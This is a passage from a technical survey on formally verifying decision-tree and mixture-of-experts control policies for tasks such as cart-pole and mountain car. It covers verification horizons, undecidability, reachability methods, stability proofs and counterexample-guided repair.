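The mixtures' largest advantage over single trees was on the lunar lander, where VIPER's best tree scored about 215 and the best hard mixture scored over 260. Larger trees would probably not have closed the gap, because VIPER's returns stopped improving at a depth of about 20. VIPER's 215 is far above the −150 that Marton and colleagues measured for distilled trees, but their figure is an average for trees of depth 8, while VIPER's is the best score from many deeper trees.

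Some of the mixtures' advantage comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores. When Vasić and colleagues ran their best lunar lander policies again, none of the hard mixtures scored above 248. On the pendulum, the hard mixture that had scored −120.3 fell to −177.0, and they call the pendulum results inconclusive. Mixtures also get more chances at a lucky score because they have more settings to try than trees, including the number of experts and the gate's learning rate. On the mountain car, a single tree of depth 5 scored −98.2 in the second round, almost the same as the best mixture's −97.9.

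The lunar lander mixture that scored 261.9 beat its teacher by 71 points while choosing the same action only 55% of the time, so agreement with the teacher is again a poor guide to return. All seven of its experts have depth 0, which means each always takes the same action and the policy contains no tree tests. The gate's slanted boundaries alone determine which action the policy takes in each state. The same is true of the best policies for the acrobot and the cart-pole. On these three tasks, the results support using linear boundaries more than they support combining trees.

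### The cart-pole mixture

The hard mixture that Vasić and colleagues print for the cart-pole is equivalent to a single rule:

$$\text{push right if } \; 2.18\,x + 7.22\,v + 20.64\,\theta + 25.33\,\omega > -1, \; \text{ otherwise push left.}$$

It agrees with the teacher in over 99% of states, compared with about 97% for the best VIPER tree, which has depth 6. The rule depends mostly on the pole's angle and angular velocity, and less on the cart's position and velocity. It pushes right more readily when the cart is already too far right, because pushing right tips the pole to the left, and the cart then has to move left to get back under it.

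A single oblique split can express the same rule without experts or a gate, and its local robustness is easy to calculate. The absolute weights sum to 55.37, so changing every variable by up to $\varepsilon$ changes the weighted sum by at most $55.37\varepsilon$. With all four variables at zero, the weighted sum is 1 above the threshold, so the robustness radius is $1/55.37 \approx 0.018$. The three-leaf tree of Schilling and colleagues has a radius of 0.014 at the same state.

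To prove safety, Vasić and colleagues reused Bastani and colleagues' query, with the same ten-step horizon and linear approximation of the motion. Every hard mixture they checked passed. Z3 took between 5.5 and 11.7 seconds with two experts and up to 336 seconds with eight. Bastani and colleagues reported 1.5 seconds for their tree, but on a different computer.

The number of experts affected verification time more than the depth of their trees did, probably because a test in a tree limits one variable, which a solver can handle as a simple bound, while a comparison between two experts involves all four variables. Eight experts require 28 such comparisons at each step, and two require one. Over ten steps, two experts of depth 0 have 1,024 possible sequences of actions, while eight have about a billion sequences of experts. Verification time grew far less than the number of sequences, so Z3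 evidently ruled out most of them early.

These proofs show that Z3 can handle a slanted gate, at least for small mixtures and short horizons. Like the ten-step proof for a single tree, they provide little evidence about whether the policies are safe.

### Slanted boundaries and boxes

The box-based verifier of König and colleagues relies on axis-aligned splits, which cut a box into smaller boxes. A slanted boundary cuts a box into pieces that are not boxes, so the verifier has to enclose each piece in a new box, and the new boxes overlap.

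The cart-pole rule above shows how much this can matter. Suppose the cart is at rest in the centre, and $\theta$ and $\omega$ each lie between −0.05 and 0.05. The rule pushes left only in a triangle that covers 16% of this square, at the corner where both values are most negative. The smallest box around this triangle covers 32%. The remaining states, where the rule pushes right, touch all four sides of the square, so the smallest box around them is the whole square. The verifier therefore has to consider both pushes for 32% of the states, although the policy chooses only one in each.

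The two pushes have opposite effects on the pole, so the surplus states soon lead to motion that the policy would never produce. A box-based verifier can reduce the surplus by first cutting the square into smaller boxes, but it then has to approximate the slanted boundary with a staircase, which the mixture let the policy avoid. The verifier may have to do this at every step.

The same verifier can also use *zonotopes* instead of boxes. These are symmetric shapes with flat, possibly slanted sides, such as parallelograms. Linear motion turns a zonotope into another zonotope, so the verifier can calculate this step exactly. Cutting a zonotope usually leaves a piece that is not a zonotope, even if the split is axis-aligned, so the verifier has to enclose the piece in a larger zonotope. Slanted splits therefore add less of a disadvantage for zonotopes than for boxes. König and colleagues report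 that the better choice depends on the environment, and they used zonotopes for the mountain car and boxes for the cart-pole.

### Oblique trees and other mixtures

An oblique tree can also represent slanted boundaries, without a separate gate. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) points out that an axis-aligned tree is the special case in which each test has only one non-zero weight. The paper uses oblique trees for bridge maintenance, where a weighted sum can serve as a health index and a split can trigger an action. Good weights are hard to find, however. Kohler and colleagues extend CART to search for oblique splits, which takes $p + 1$ times as long as ordinary CART for $p$ variables, or five times as long for the cart-pole's four variables. A mixture's gate instead learns its weights by gradient descent.

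In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) convert ReLU networks that choose among a few actions into exactly equivalent oblique trees. Their algorithm splits the state space wherever a ReLU node switches between active and inactive, and leaves out branches that no state can reach. Once the pattern of active nodes is fixed, the network's outputs are linear, so a few more oblique splits determine which output is largest. They call the results "soft" trees, but each state follows only one path, as in an ordinary oblique tree.

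Because the conversion is exact, a proof about the tree also covers the network. Chang and colleagues found that verifying the tree was up to 21 times as fast as verifying the network on the mountain car and up to twice as fast on the cart-pole. The number of nodes in the tree grows polynomially with the width of the network's widest hidden layer, but a network with many layers can have exponentially many linear pieces. In their cart-pole experiments, Vasić and colleagues used a teacher with a single hidden layer of eight nodes. If those were ReLU nodes, verifying the teacher itself may have been feasible.

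Other mixtures use experts that are not trees. In *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning From a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (Tateo, 2022), experts choose an action according to how far the state is from typical example states taken from recorded episodes. The policies matched neural networks' performance on standard control tasks and were easier for people to inspect.

*SMoSE* (Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2024) uses a gate like that of MoËT$_h$, which picks the expert with the highest linear score. Each of its eight experts is a linear function that computes a continuous action, such as the forces on a robot's joints. SMoSE trains the gate and the experts together on the reward, without a teacher. On the walking robot Walker2d, its policy had an average return of 4,224, while the other interpretable methods in the comparison reached at most 1,090. It also came first on four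 of the other five tasks, but on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, it scored 45 and the best alternative scored 280.

A solver could encode this policy with linear formulas, because both the gate and the experts are linear. The robots' motion is much harder to model, because it involves many joints and contact with the ground. Vincze and colleagues present their work as a contribution to performance and interpretability, not verification. After training, they distil the gate into small decision trees that people can read. These trees only approximate the gate, so a proof that used them would not apply to the policy that runs on the robots.

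The longest horizon reported for a verified mixture in this work is ten steps. König and colleagues also say that the earlier cart-pole proofs cover ten steps, for both single trees and mixtures. Their own proofs cover much longer horizons, but only for single axis-aligned trees. Marzari and colleagues list no mixtures of trees in their 2026 survey, but the survey is limited to neural networks, so this is weak evidence that no proof over a longer horizon exists.

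## Can a proof cover continuous time and an unlimited horizon?

A proof can cover both continuous time and an unlimited horizon, at least for some policies. Schilling and colleagues proved that their three-leaf tree keeps the cart-pole's pole upright forever, including at every moment between its decisions. No algorithm can settle such questions for every tree, so whether a proof over an unlimited horizon succeeds depends on the policy and environment.

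### Why no verifier can always answer

The hardness result already holds for a very simple environment, in which each action adds a fixed amount to each state variable:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + u_t .$$

The change depends only on the action, not on the current state. Even so, a tree in this environment can run any computer program.

The proof uses a *two-counter machine*, a minimal computer with two whole-number counters and a numbered list of instructions. It is extremely slow, but it can perform any computation. The state has three variables, one for each counter and one for the current line number. The tree tests the line number to find the current instruction, and the action at the leaf carries it out. For an instruction on line 3, the tree works like this:

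| Instruction on line 3 | Further test | Change to counter 1, counter 2 and line number |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to counter 1 | none | 1, 0, 1 |
| Subtract 1 from counter 1 | counter 1 ≤ 0 | 0, 0, 1 if true; −1, 0, 1 if false |
| Jump to line 7 if counter 1 is zero | counter 1 ≤ 0 | 0, 0, 4 if true; 0, 0, 1 if false |
| Stop | none | 0, 0, −3 |

The goal is line number 0, and only the stop instruction leads there. The policy therefore reaches its goal if and only if the program stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, so the reach-avoid problem is undecidable when the horizon is unlimited.

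With a limited horizon, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The proof is similar, but it simulates a computer with a fixed amount of memory, using one state variable for each memory cell. It also needs horizons that are exponentially long in the size of the problem's description, which is possible because a number like $2^{100}$ takes only 31 digits to write. For horizons of a few hundred steps, the main obstacle is still the number of possible leaf sequences.

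These results rule out a verifier that always answers correctly. Sound verifiers that settle many cases but sometimes give up or run forever are still possible, as are complete methods for restricted problems. The counters in the construction can grow without limit. If every state variable is instead a whole number in a fixed range, there are finitely many states, and an exhaustive search must end. The cart-pole, however, has real-valued states and nonlinear motion, and reachability for nonlinear systems in general is undecidable even without a policy.

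### Between two decisions

A real cart and pole move continuously, while the policy acts only at fixed intervals. If $\tau$ is the control period, the policy reads the state at times $0, \tau, 2\tau$ and so on, and holds each action until the next reading:

$$\dot{s}(t) = f(s(t), u_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(s(k\tau)), \qquad k\tau \leq t < (k+1)\tau .$$

Here $\dot{s}$ is the rate at which the state changes. A check at only the sampling instants can miss a violation that begins and ends between two of them.

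Suppose the pole must stay within 0.06 radians of upright. At one sample, it leans right by 0.0595 radians and is swinging further right at 0.137 radians per second. The policy pushes right, which slows the swing. With the benchmark's constants, the pole stops after 0.01 seconds and then swings back, so after 0.02 seconds it is at 0.0595 radians again. Both samples are within the limit, but the pole exceeded it between them, reaching about 0.0602 radians at the halfway point.

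If the acceleration never exceeds $a$, a variable can rise above both of its sampled values by at most $a\tau^2/8$, where $\tau$ is the control period. For the cart-pole this is only about 0.0007 radians, so a discrete-time proof could allow for it by using a slightly tighter limit, provided its model gives the correct states at the sampling instants. Because the bound grows with the square of the control period, a period of 0.2 seconds, as in one of the systems that Schilling and colleagues verified, allows an excursion 100 times as large as the cart-pole's for the same acceleration.

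### Following a set of states through the tree

The algorithm of Schilling and colleagues covers the whole interval between decisions. It keeps a list of sets of states and repeats these steps:

1. Take a set from the list and pass it down the tree. If the whole set is on one side of a test, follow that branch. If the test's boundary crosses the set, cut the set in two and follow both branches.
2. For each piece, use the action at its leaf to compute an over-approximation of all states during the next control period, and another of the states at the end of the period.
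3. Record the states during the period, so that they can be compared with the error set. Add the states at the end of the period to the list.

The first two decisions of the three-leaf cart-pole tree show how this works. Suppose $\theta$ and $\omega$ both start between −0.05 and 0.05. The test $\theta \leq -0.014$ splits this set in two. The values below come from the small-angle approximation with the benchmark's constants.

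| Starting angle | First push | Angle after 0.02 s | Angular velocity after 0.02 s | Second push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 to −0.014 | left | −0.048 to −0.010 | 0.227 to 0.339 | left or right |
| −0.014 to 0.05 | right | −0.018 to 0.048 | −0.347 to −0.227 | left |

The piece in the first row crosses the boundary at −0.014 again, and the two sides now get different pushes, so the algorithm has to cut it. The piece in the second row crosses the same boundary, but all of its states have an angular velocity below −0.201, so both leaves push left and the piece can stay whole.

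The algorithm computes the motion with *Taylor models*, each consisting of a polynomial and an interval that is guaranteed to contain the polynomial's error. One example is $x^2 - x + 1$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, with an error of up to 0.5 either way. The polynomial ranges from 0.75 to 3, so the model covers all values from 0.25 to 3.5. With several variables, the polynomials can describe curved sets and track how the variables depend on each other, which a box cannot do. A polynomial in time also covers the states between decisions. Substituting the whole interval from 0 to $\tau$ for time gives the states during the period, and substituting $\tau$ alone gives the states at its end.

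Most of the precision is lost in the cuts, because cutting a curved set exactly is difficult and the program instead encloses the set in a box and cuts the box. One remedy is to divide the start set into smaller parts, so that each part is more likely to lie on one side of a boundary. In the worst case, the number of sets still grows exponentially, as in the discrete-time method of König and colleagues.

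Schilling and colleagues also tried JuliaReach, a general tool for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches. On the cart-pole, it took 22 seconds for the first four control periods and did not get past the fifth, when it first had to split a set. JuliaReach checks every possible switch between actions, whereas the specialised algorithm follows only the branches that the current set can take, often just one.

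### When no new states appear

A verifier can prove safety for all time by finding an *invariant*, a set that the closed loop never leaves. If $F(I)$ denotes the states one control period after those in $I$, the set $I$ must satisfy

$$S_0 \subseteq I, \qquad F(I) \subseteq I .$$

Every state in $I$ must also be safe, and so must every state the system passes through before the next decision. In the toy Pong proof, the researchers worked out the invariant from the geometry of the game, while Schilling and colleagues let their algorithm find one.

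At each step, the algorithm checks whether each new set lies entirely within the sets it has already found. If so, it doesn't need to follow that set, because it already follows all the states in it. When this is true of every new set, the algorithm has reached a *fixpoint*, and the sets it has found together form an invariant. The invariant may include states that the closed loop never reaches, as long as the algorithm has followed those states too.

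Checking whether one Taylor model contains another is hard, so the program makes this comparison only after a cut, when the sets are boxes. The method also requires that neither the policy nor the motion depends on time. It is not guaranteed to reach a fixpoint. The sets may keep growing, either because the real system keeps reaching new states or because the over-approximation becomes too loose.

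Proofs over an unlimited horizon also exist for neural networks. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, had already introduced a method that finds invariants for networks with ReLU nodes. It encloses the reachable states in flat-sided shapes and works with linear and nonlinear motion.

### The unlimited cart-pole proof

For the cart-pole, Schilling and colleagues proved that the angle never exceeds 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees. (Their text says 0.06 degrees, but the start set already contains angles of 0.05 radians.) They used the benchmark's start set plus a second box where the pole may swing at up to 0.2 radians per second. The analysis covered 25 control periods, or half a second, and the fixpoint extended the result to all time.

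This is a far longer horizon than the ten steps that Bastani and colleagues proved with Z3, or the 92.7 steps that König and colleagues reached on average. However, König and colleagues also required the cart to stay on its track, and this proof does not show that it does. The algorithm found a fixpoint only for the pole's angle and angular velocity, which is enough for a claim about the angle because neither the tree nor the pole's motion depends on the cart's position or velocity.

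The cart may well leave the track, because it has to accelerate in the direction of the lean to keep the pole from falling. Both of the tree's thresholds are left of zero, so the pole is likely to lean slightly left on average. If the average lean is 0.01 radians, the cart accelerates to the left at about 0.1 metres per second squared and, starting from rest, passes the benchmark's limit of 2.4 metres after about seven seconds. A policy that this proof shows will balance the pole forever can therefore still fail a ten-second episode of the benchmark.

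Schilling and colleagues' printed cart-pole equations also differ from the benchmark's in one term, so gravity and the pushes turn the pole only about 55% as strongly as in the benchmark. If their program used the printed equations, the proof applies to this gentler system rather than the benchmark.

### Results on four systems

Schilling and colleagues also verified trees for a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), the acrobot and the mountain car. They give two sets of running times, one in a table of averages over ten runs and one in the text.

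| System | Nodes in the tree | What the proof covers | Average of ten runs | Time in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 177 | 30 decisions, or 6 seconds | 84 s | 6.5 min |
| Cart-pole | 5 | the pole's angle, for all time | 15 s | 40 s |
| Acrobot, smaller tree | 7 | reaching the target height | 101 s | 100 s |
| Acrobot, larger tree | 9 | reaching the target height | 113 s | 112 s |
| Mountain car | 9 | reaching the top within 132 steps | 7 s | 16 s |

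The paper's appendix does not explain the differences. Schilling and colleagues note in their code's instructions that each verification runs twice because the first run includes compilation. Compilation might account for part of the gap, but it does not explain why the acrobot's times nearly agree. The averages are the better guide to the method's speed because they come from repeated runs.

The quadrotor has the most complex policy of the four. Its state has three position and three velocity variables, and a tree of depth 10 chooses among eight combinations of pitch, roll and thrust. The task is to follow a planned path to a goal region without leaving a safety corridor. The tree learned from 500 examples of a neural network's decisions. Its actions also depend on the position along the plan, and therefore on time, so the fixpoint check does not apply.

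Another team had already verified the neural network itself. They had to divide the start set into 16 parts, which took between 10 and 59 minutes each, so the whole proof took about 2.7 to 15.7 hours of computing. Schilling and colleagues verified the tree for the entire start set at once. Even with the slower figure of 6.5 minutes, this was at least 24 times as fast. The tools and policies were different, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the tree structure.

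The acrobot proofs cover only a single start point and a square of start angles 0.001 radians wide, with both links at rest. The cart-pole's start box is larger, at 0.1 wide in each of its four variables. The mountain car also starts at rest, at positions between −0.505 and −0.445. It moves in discrete steps, so the algorithm only has to compute the states at the end of each step.

Schilling and colleagues found that a tree's size poorly predicts how hard it is to verify. Several leaves may share an action, and the closed loop may never reach some leaves. The number of times a set of states crosses a boundary matters more. This may be why they could not verify a harder version of the cart-pole, in which the pole starts hanging down and the policy has to swing it up. A swing-up takes the pole through a much larger range of states, though they report only that a preliminary attempt failed.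 They also concede that the tasks they did verify are simple enough not to require a decision tree.

### Grouping states for tree ensembles

*Policy predicate abstraction*, the method of Jain and colleagues, also covers an unlimited horizon, and it works for ensembles of trees. A predicate is a true-or-false statement about the state, such as "the robot is at least two cells from the wall". The method groups states for which the same predicates are true. With $m$ predicates there are at most $2^m$ groups, even if there are infinitely many states.

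The verifier then builds a graph of the groups, with an arrow from one group to another if the policy moves the system from some state in the first to a state in the second. Every real run follows a path in this graph. If no path leads from a start group to an unsafe one, the policy is safe for all time.

As an example, take a robot in a row of cells numbered 0 to 9. It starts in one of cells 0 to 3, and cell 9 is unsafe. The policy moves right from cells 0 to 6, left from cell 7 and right from cell 8. The robot goes right until it reaches cell 7, then moves back and forth between cells 6 and 7 forever. The predicates "at most 3" and "equal to 9" give three groups:

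| Group | Arrows to |
|---|---|
| Cells 0–3 | cells 0–3, cells 4–8 |
| Cells 4–8 | cells 4–8, cell 9 |
| Cell 9 | not needed, already unsafe |

The graph contains a path to cell 9, but no real run follows it. The last arrow exists only because of cell 8, which the robot never reaches. The verifier detects this and adds another predicate, such as "at most 7", which separates cell 8 from cells 4 to 7. The policy never moves from cell 7 to cell 8, so no arrow leads to cell 8 from the other cells. This makes cell 9 unreachable in the graph, which completes the proof.

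This cycle of checking and refining continues until it produces a proof or a real counterexample, or until the computer runs out of time or memory. For systems with infinitely many states, it may continue forever, as expected from the undecidability result.

Each possible arrow requires a query to a solver. An ensemble policy scores each action by summing the values from several trees, then takes the action with the highest score. The Veritas solver looks for a state where a given action's score exceeds all the others. It is fast but only accepts conditions in the form of a box. The rule that the robot moves one cell to the right, $x' = x + 1$, is not a box because it relates the new position to the old one.

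Jain and colleagues get around this by adding trees to the ensemble. They treat the new position $x'$ as another input. For every pair of values that breaks the rule, they add a small tree that lowers the action's score so much that it can't be the highest. In the example, nine of the 100 pairs of positions satisfy the rule, so this takes 91 extra trees. The number of trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in a rule, but each rule in their problems involves only a few. For real-valued variables, they use the thresholds in the ensemble to divide the values into ranges and penalise combinations of ranges instead.

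### What the ensemble experiments show

Three of the four groups of tasks have whole-number states. One of these is the Airbus task, in which parts arrive by plane in one order and a factory requests them in another. Racks hold the waiting parts, and a state is unsafe if every rack is full. The proof covers every possible arrival order and request order.

The fourth task uses a small robot called Turtlebot, which has real-valued sensor readings. Earlier work had checked only that the robot never drives forward when a wall is directly in front of it. Jain and colleagues checked whether it ever hits a wall that starts $K$ steps away. For a safe neural network, the verification time did not grow with $K$, because the method always found the same small set of predicates that made the policy safe.

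Another network did hit the wall, but the tree ensembles copied from it were safe because they turned away in the last step instead of driving forward. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training encouraged the trees to differ from their teacher. Finding a teacher unsafe therefore does not show that its student is unsafe either.

Jain and colleagues report that, as far as they could verify, the best ensemble was safe whenever its teacher was. On the whole-number tasks, they first discarded every policy that failed in simulation, so the result applies to policies that had already passed thousands of tests. It does not show how often distillation produces a safe policy.

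They also compared their method with nuXmv, a general verification tool. Their method was faster for stacking blocks and for most of the transport tasks, but some nuXmv settings were faster on the Airbus task when policies could choose only among the actions available in each state. On the Turtlebot, nuXmv ran out of time or memory in every case.

In *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, Schubert and Höller rely on the whole-number tasks having finitely many states. They start from the set of all start states and repeatedly compute every state that the policy can reach next. The search ends when it finds no new states, as in the algorithm of Schilling and colleagues, but here the sets are exact. To store very large sets, they use *binary decision diagrams*, which are decision trees over yes-or-no variables with identical branches merged.

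Computing the policy's action for every possible state in advance was often the slowest part, so the best version computes actions only for states the search has just reached. This version reached a verdict on 27 of 30 policies from Jain and colleagues' benchmarks, and predicate abstraction reached one on 26. The two methods took similar times on the smallest problems, but on one larger block-stacking task the new method took 138 seconds and predicate abstraction took 3,153.

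Other versions of the new method settled two of the three remaining policies. Of the 30 policies, 28 are safe and one is unsafe. For the last one, Schubert and Höller could show only that no unsafe path has 28 steps or fewer. The search must eventually end because there are finitely many states, but it can need more than 12 hours or 4 gigabytes of memory.

### Proving stability near the balance point

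Staying within 0.06 radians forever is weaker than stability, which requires the state to converge to the balance point. The three-leaf tree cannot achieve stability with full pushes alone, but Bastani and colleagues proved stability for a different kind of cart-pole tree.

The standard proof uses a *Lyapunov function* $V$, which works like a measure of energy. It has to satisfy

$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(s) > 0 \;\text{ and }\; \dot{V}(s) < 0 \;\text{ for every other } s \text{ in the region.}$$

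If $V$ keeps falling until it reaches zero, the state has to approach the balance point. For example, suppose a single variable moves according to $\dot{s} = -s + s^3$. With $V(s) = s^2$, the rate of change is

$$\dot{V} = 2s\,\dot{s} = -2s^2(1 - s^2),$$

which is negative whenever $s$ is between −1 and 1 but not zero. The system is therefore stable from any start between −1 and 1. Outside this range, the cubic term pushes the state away from zero.

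Bastani and colleagues' first tree and its neural teacher were both unstable, so they switched to a teacher from control theory, an *iterative linear quadratic regulator*. This method uses the equations of motion to compute forces that return the system to a target, and it is stable for a linear approximation of the motion. The new tree had three nodes, and each of its two leaves computed a force as a weighted sum of the state variables. The tree also achieved the maximum return of 200.

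Near the balance point, only one leaf applies, so the policy is a single linear formula. Bastani and colleagues looked for a function of the form $V(s) = s^\top P s$, a weighted sum of squares and products of the state variables. They chose the matrix $P$ so that the conditions hold for the linear approximation. They then looked for the largest $\rho$ for which $V$ also decreases over time everywhere in the region $V(s) \leq \rho$ when a more accurate model is used.

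This requires proving that a polynomial is never negative, which a program can do by writing it as a sum of squares. For instance, $x^2 - 2xy + 2y^2$ equals $(x - y)^2 + y^2$, so it cannot be negative. For the cart-pole, the search took 3.9 seconds, and the resulting region contains every state in which all four variables are between −0.03 and 0.03. A method that checked small cells of the state space one by one ran for more than ten minutes and covered a $10^{-15}$ fraction of the region's volume.

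The guaranteed box makes up only $0.6^4$, or about 13%, of the volume of the benchmark's start box, which extends to 0.05 in each variable. The full region is larger and may contain more of the start states, but the published result does not guarantee stability from all of them.

The proof also relies on the state staying within one leaf region. Bastani and colleagues take the part of the region $V(s) \leq \rho$ that lies inside the leaf region, which does not guarantee this in general. A pole that is upright but swinging moves away from the balance point before it returns. On the way, it could cross a split, where the other leaf takes over, even though $V$ was falling until then. Reducing $\rho$ until the whole region $V(s) \leq \rho$ fits inside the leaf region would fix this. Whether that would shrink the guaranteed box depends on where the tree's split is, which the paper does not state.

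The "more accurate model" is a Taylor polynomial of degree 5. Unlike the Taylor models that Schilling and colleagues use, it has no interval to account for its error. The error is tiny this close to the balance point, but strictly speaking, the proof applies to the polynomial, not the original equations.

The stability proof also assumes that the policy adjusts the force continuously, not once per control period. This can matter if the policy reacts strongly. Suppose a variable moves according to $\dot{s} = u$ and the policy sets $u = -ks$. With continuous adjustment, the variable approaches zero for any positive $k$. If the policy holds each action for a period $\tau$, the next sampled value is $(1 - k\tau)s$. With a period of 0.02 seconds, any $k$ above 100 makes the variable overshoot zero by more each time. A controller proven stable in continuous time can therefore be unstable on a computer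 that updates the action 50 times a second.

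## What does a failed check show, and can the policy be repaired?

If a verifier reports that a policy is unsafe, either the policy fails or the verifier's approximation is too loose. A solution from an SMT solver is a complete trajectory that violates the property, so the policy does fail in the model the formula describes. An "unsafe" verdict from a method that over-approximates may be *spurious*, meaning that no real trajectory violates the property. A real failure shows where the policy needs repair, and engineers can try to fix it by hand or by retraining.

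### Real and spurious counterexamples

An engineer can replay an SMT solver's solution in a simulator. If the formula uses a linear approximation of the motion, the replay should use the original equations, because a trajectory that barely exceeds the limit in the approximation may stay just within it under those equations.

Over-approximation can make a verifier report a violation that cannot happen. Suppose the pole's angle $\theta$ is between −0.05 and 0.05 radians and its angular velocity is $\omega = -4\theta$, so it is always swinging back towards upright. One step later, the angle is $\theta + 0.02\,\omega = 0.92\,\theta$, which is at most 0.046 in either direction. A verifier that encloses these states in a box has to combine every angle with every angular velocity from −0.2 to 0.2. The box therefore includes a pole that leans right by 0.05 radians and is swinging further right at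 0.2 radians per second, which gives a next angle of 0.054. If the limit is 0.052, the verifier reports a violation.

Simulation can help tell a real failure from a false alarm caused by over-approximation, but it has to begin from the right states. The flagged set may include states that the closed loop never reaches, and a run from one of these can cross the limit without showing a real failure. The engineer should instead trace the flagged set back to the start states it came from and run the closed loop from a sample of those. If any run fails, the failure is real. If none does, the question stays open, because the failing start states may be too rare to appear in the sample. The engineer can also divide the start region into smaller boxes and verify each one, which gives tighter approximations.

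König and colleagues used both methods. For the mountain car, they ran 1,024 episodes from each of 2,737 start intervals that their verifier could not prove safe. In 98.6% of these intervals, at least one episode missed the goal, so nearly all the "unsafe" verdicts were correct. For the cart-pole, they took the part of the start box that led to the first violation and divided it into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, the verifier then got past the step where it had reported the violation for every smaller box. Many of the cart-pole violations were therefore spurious, at least at that step.

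Predicate abstraction can also produce spurious paths, as in the example of the robot that never reaches cell 8. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) point out in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* that a path can also be spurious when the environment allows a trajectory along all of it but the policy would choose a different action somewhere on it.

The usual response is to refine the approximation and try again, as Jain and colleagues do by adding predicates. However, *Sampling-Based Resolution-Complete Algorithms for Safety Falsification of Linear Systems* (2008) notes that refinement may never end. An over-approximation is enough to prove that a system is safe, but proving that it is unsafe requires the exact reachable set, an actual failing trajectory, or an *under-approximation* that overlaps the error set. An under-approximation contains only states that the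 closed loop can certainly reach. Schilling and colleagues list under-approximation methods for tree policies as future work.

### Repairing the Pong tree by hand

The toy Pong tree had a real fault, which made the paddle move back and forth when the ball started near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues examined this counterexample by hand and found a region of the state space where the tree chose a clearly poor action. They added a node at the top of the tree that detects these states and chooses a safer action. The old tree still handles all other states.

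A tree makes this kind of repair practical because an engineer can follow the failing state to its leaf and see which other states reach that leaf. The edit changes the action only in the states the new test selects. In a neural network, changing a weight to correct one action can alter the actions in many unrelated states.

Even a small edit to the tree requires a new proof, because trajectories from other start states may pass through the edited region and continue differently. The old results no longer apply to those trajectories. Bastani and colleagues reran the full check, and the edited tree passed.

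Lengthening the paddle from 8 to 9 units, without changing the tree, also removed the fault. This repair changes the environment, so designers can use it only if they can modify the machine. Its success shows that the original tree missed by a small margin.

One repair was enough here, but a policy may have many faults, and correcting one can create another. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) describes the general procedure as a loop that searches for counterexamples, changes the policy to remove them and searches again. If the search uses a verifier, the policy is safe when the loop ends, but the loop is not guaranteed to end. Bastani and colleagues left automatic repair of trees as an open problem.

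### Automatic repair with VESPA

König and colleagues automate the loop in VESPA (short for "verifiable symbolic policy adaptation"). It starts from a trained axis-aligned tree, which in their experiments comes from SYMPOL, and repeats these steps:

1. Follow boxes or zonotopes of states through the closed loop until one leaves the safe set or the horizon is reached. If none leaves, the tree is safe and the loop ends.
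2. Take the part of each violating set that is outside the safe set and trace it back in time, using the recorded actions.
3. Retrain the tree for 100,000 steps, with about half of the episodes starting from the regions found in step 2.
4. Verify the new tree. On the cart-pole, keep it only if the proof covers at least as many steps as before. Otherwise, retrain the previous tree again with a different random seed.

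For tasks where the policy has to reach a goal, such as the mountain car, a violating set is one that has not reached the goal by the horizon.

Tracing back is necessary because it is too late to learn anything once the pole has passed its limit. Suppose the pole has just reached $\theta = 0.215$ and $\omega = 0.9$ after a push to the left. Solving the small-angle equations backwards gives $\theta \approx 0.204$ and $\omega \approx 0.54$ one step earlier. The next angle from there is

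$$0.204 + 0.02 \times 0.54 \approx 0.215,$$

whichever way the cart moves, because a push affects the angle only after a further step. Ten steps before the failure, the pole might lean by only 0.1 radians and be swinging at 0.5 radians per second. Two pushes to the right would then stop it at about 0.115 radians, so the tree still has something to learn.

König and colleagues chose ten steps for the cart-pole after trying 2, 6, 10 and 14 on separate trees. For the mountain car, they traced all 200 steps back to the start because the car's first moves strongly affect whether it reaches the top.

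If step 2 finds $K$ regions $B_1, \dots, B_K$, the retraining episodes start from the distribution

$$\mathcal{D} = (1 - p)\,\mathcal{D}_0 + \frac{p}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{U}(B_k), \qquad p = 0.5,$$

where $\mathcal{D}_0$ is the benchmark's usual start distribution and $\mathcal{U}(B_k)$ picks a state uniformly from region $B_k$. Each region has the same chance of selection however small it is, so a failure that ordinary training would almost never encounter comes up regularly. The usual starts prevent the tree from forgetting how to handle ordinary states. Each episode lasts only for the rest of the horizon. If the violation is at step 65, for example, the episode begins with a state from step 55 and runs for 145 steps. On the cart-pole, the first unsafe state also costs 100 points.

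### What the repairs achieved

To measure how much the counterexamples contribute, König and colleagues also ran the same loop with all episodes starting from the usual distribution. This version still verifies every new tree and discards the worse ones.

| | Before repair | Repair with counterexamples | Same loop without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: mean verified steps | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
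| Cart-pole: mean return (maximum 500) | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Mountain car: start intervals proved to reach the goal | 55.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Mountain car: runs with a complete proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mountain car: mean return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On the cart-pole, the counterexamples mainly sped up retraining. The loop reached about 85 verified steps after two rounds of retraining with them and after ten rounds without them. The final difference is hard to measure because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples and in 26 of the 48 without. Each of these runs gives only a lower bound, so two of them can't be ranked against each other. König and colleagues compared pairs of runs that started from the same tree and random seed, and found that the counterexamples helped in 14 pairs and hurt in 2. The other 32 pairs were equal or impossible to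 rank.

König and colleagues attribute the lack of a 200-step cart-pole proof to the verifier's memory use rather than the retraining, and the many runs that ran out of memory support this explanation. But a tree whose verification runs out of memory at step 95 might still fail at step 96, so these runs do not show that the retrained trees are safe.

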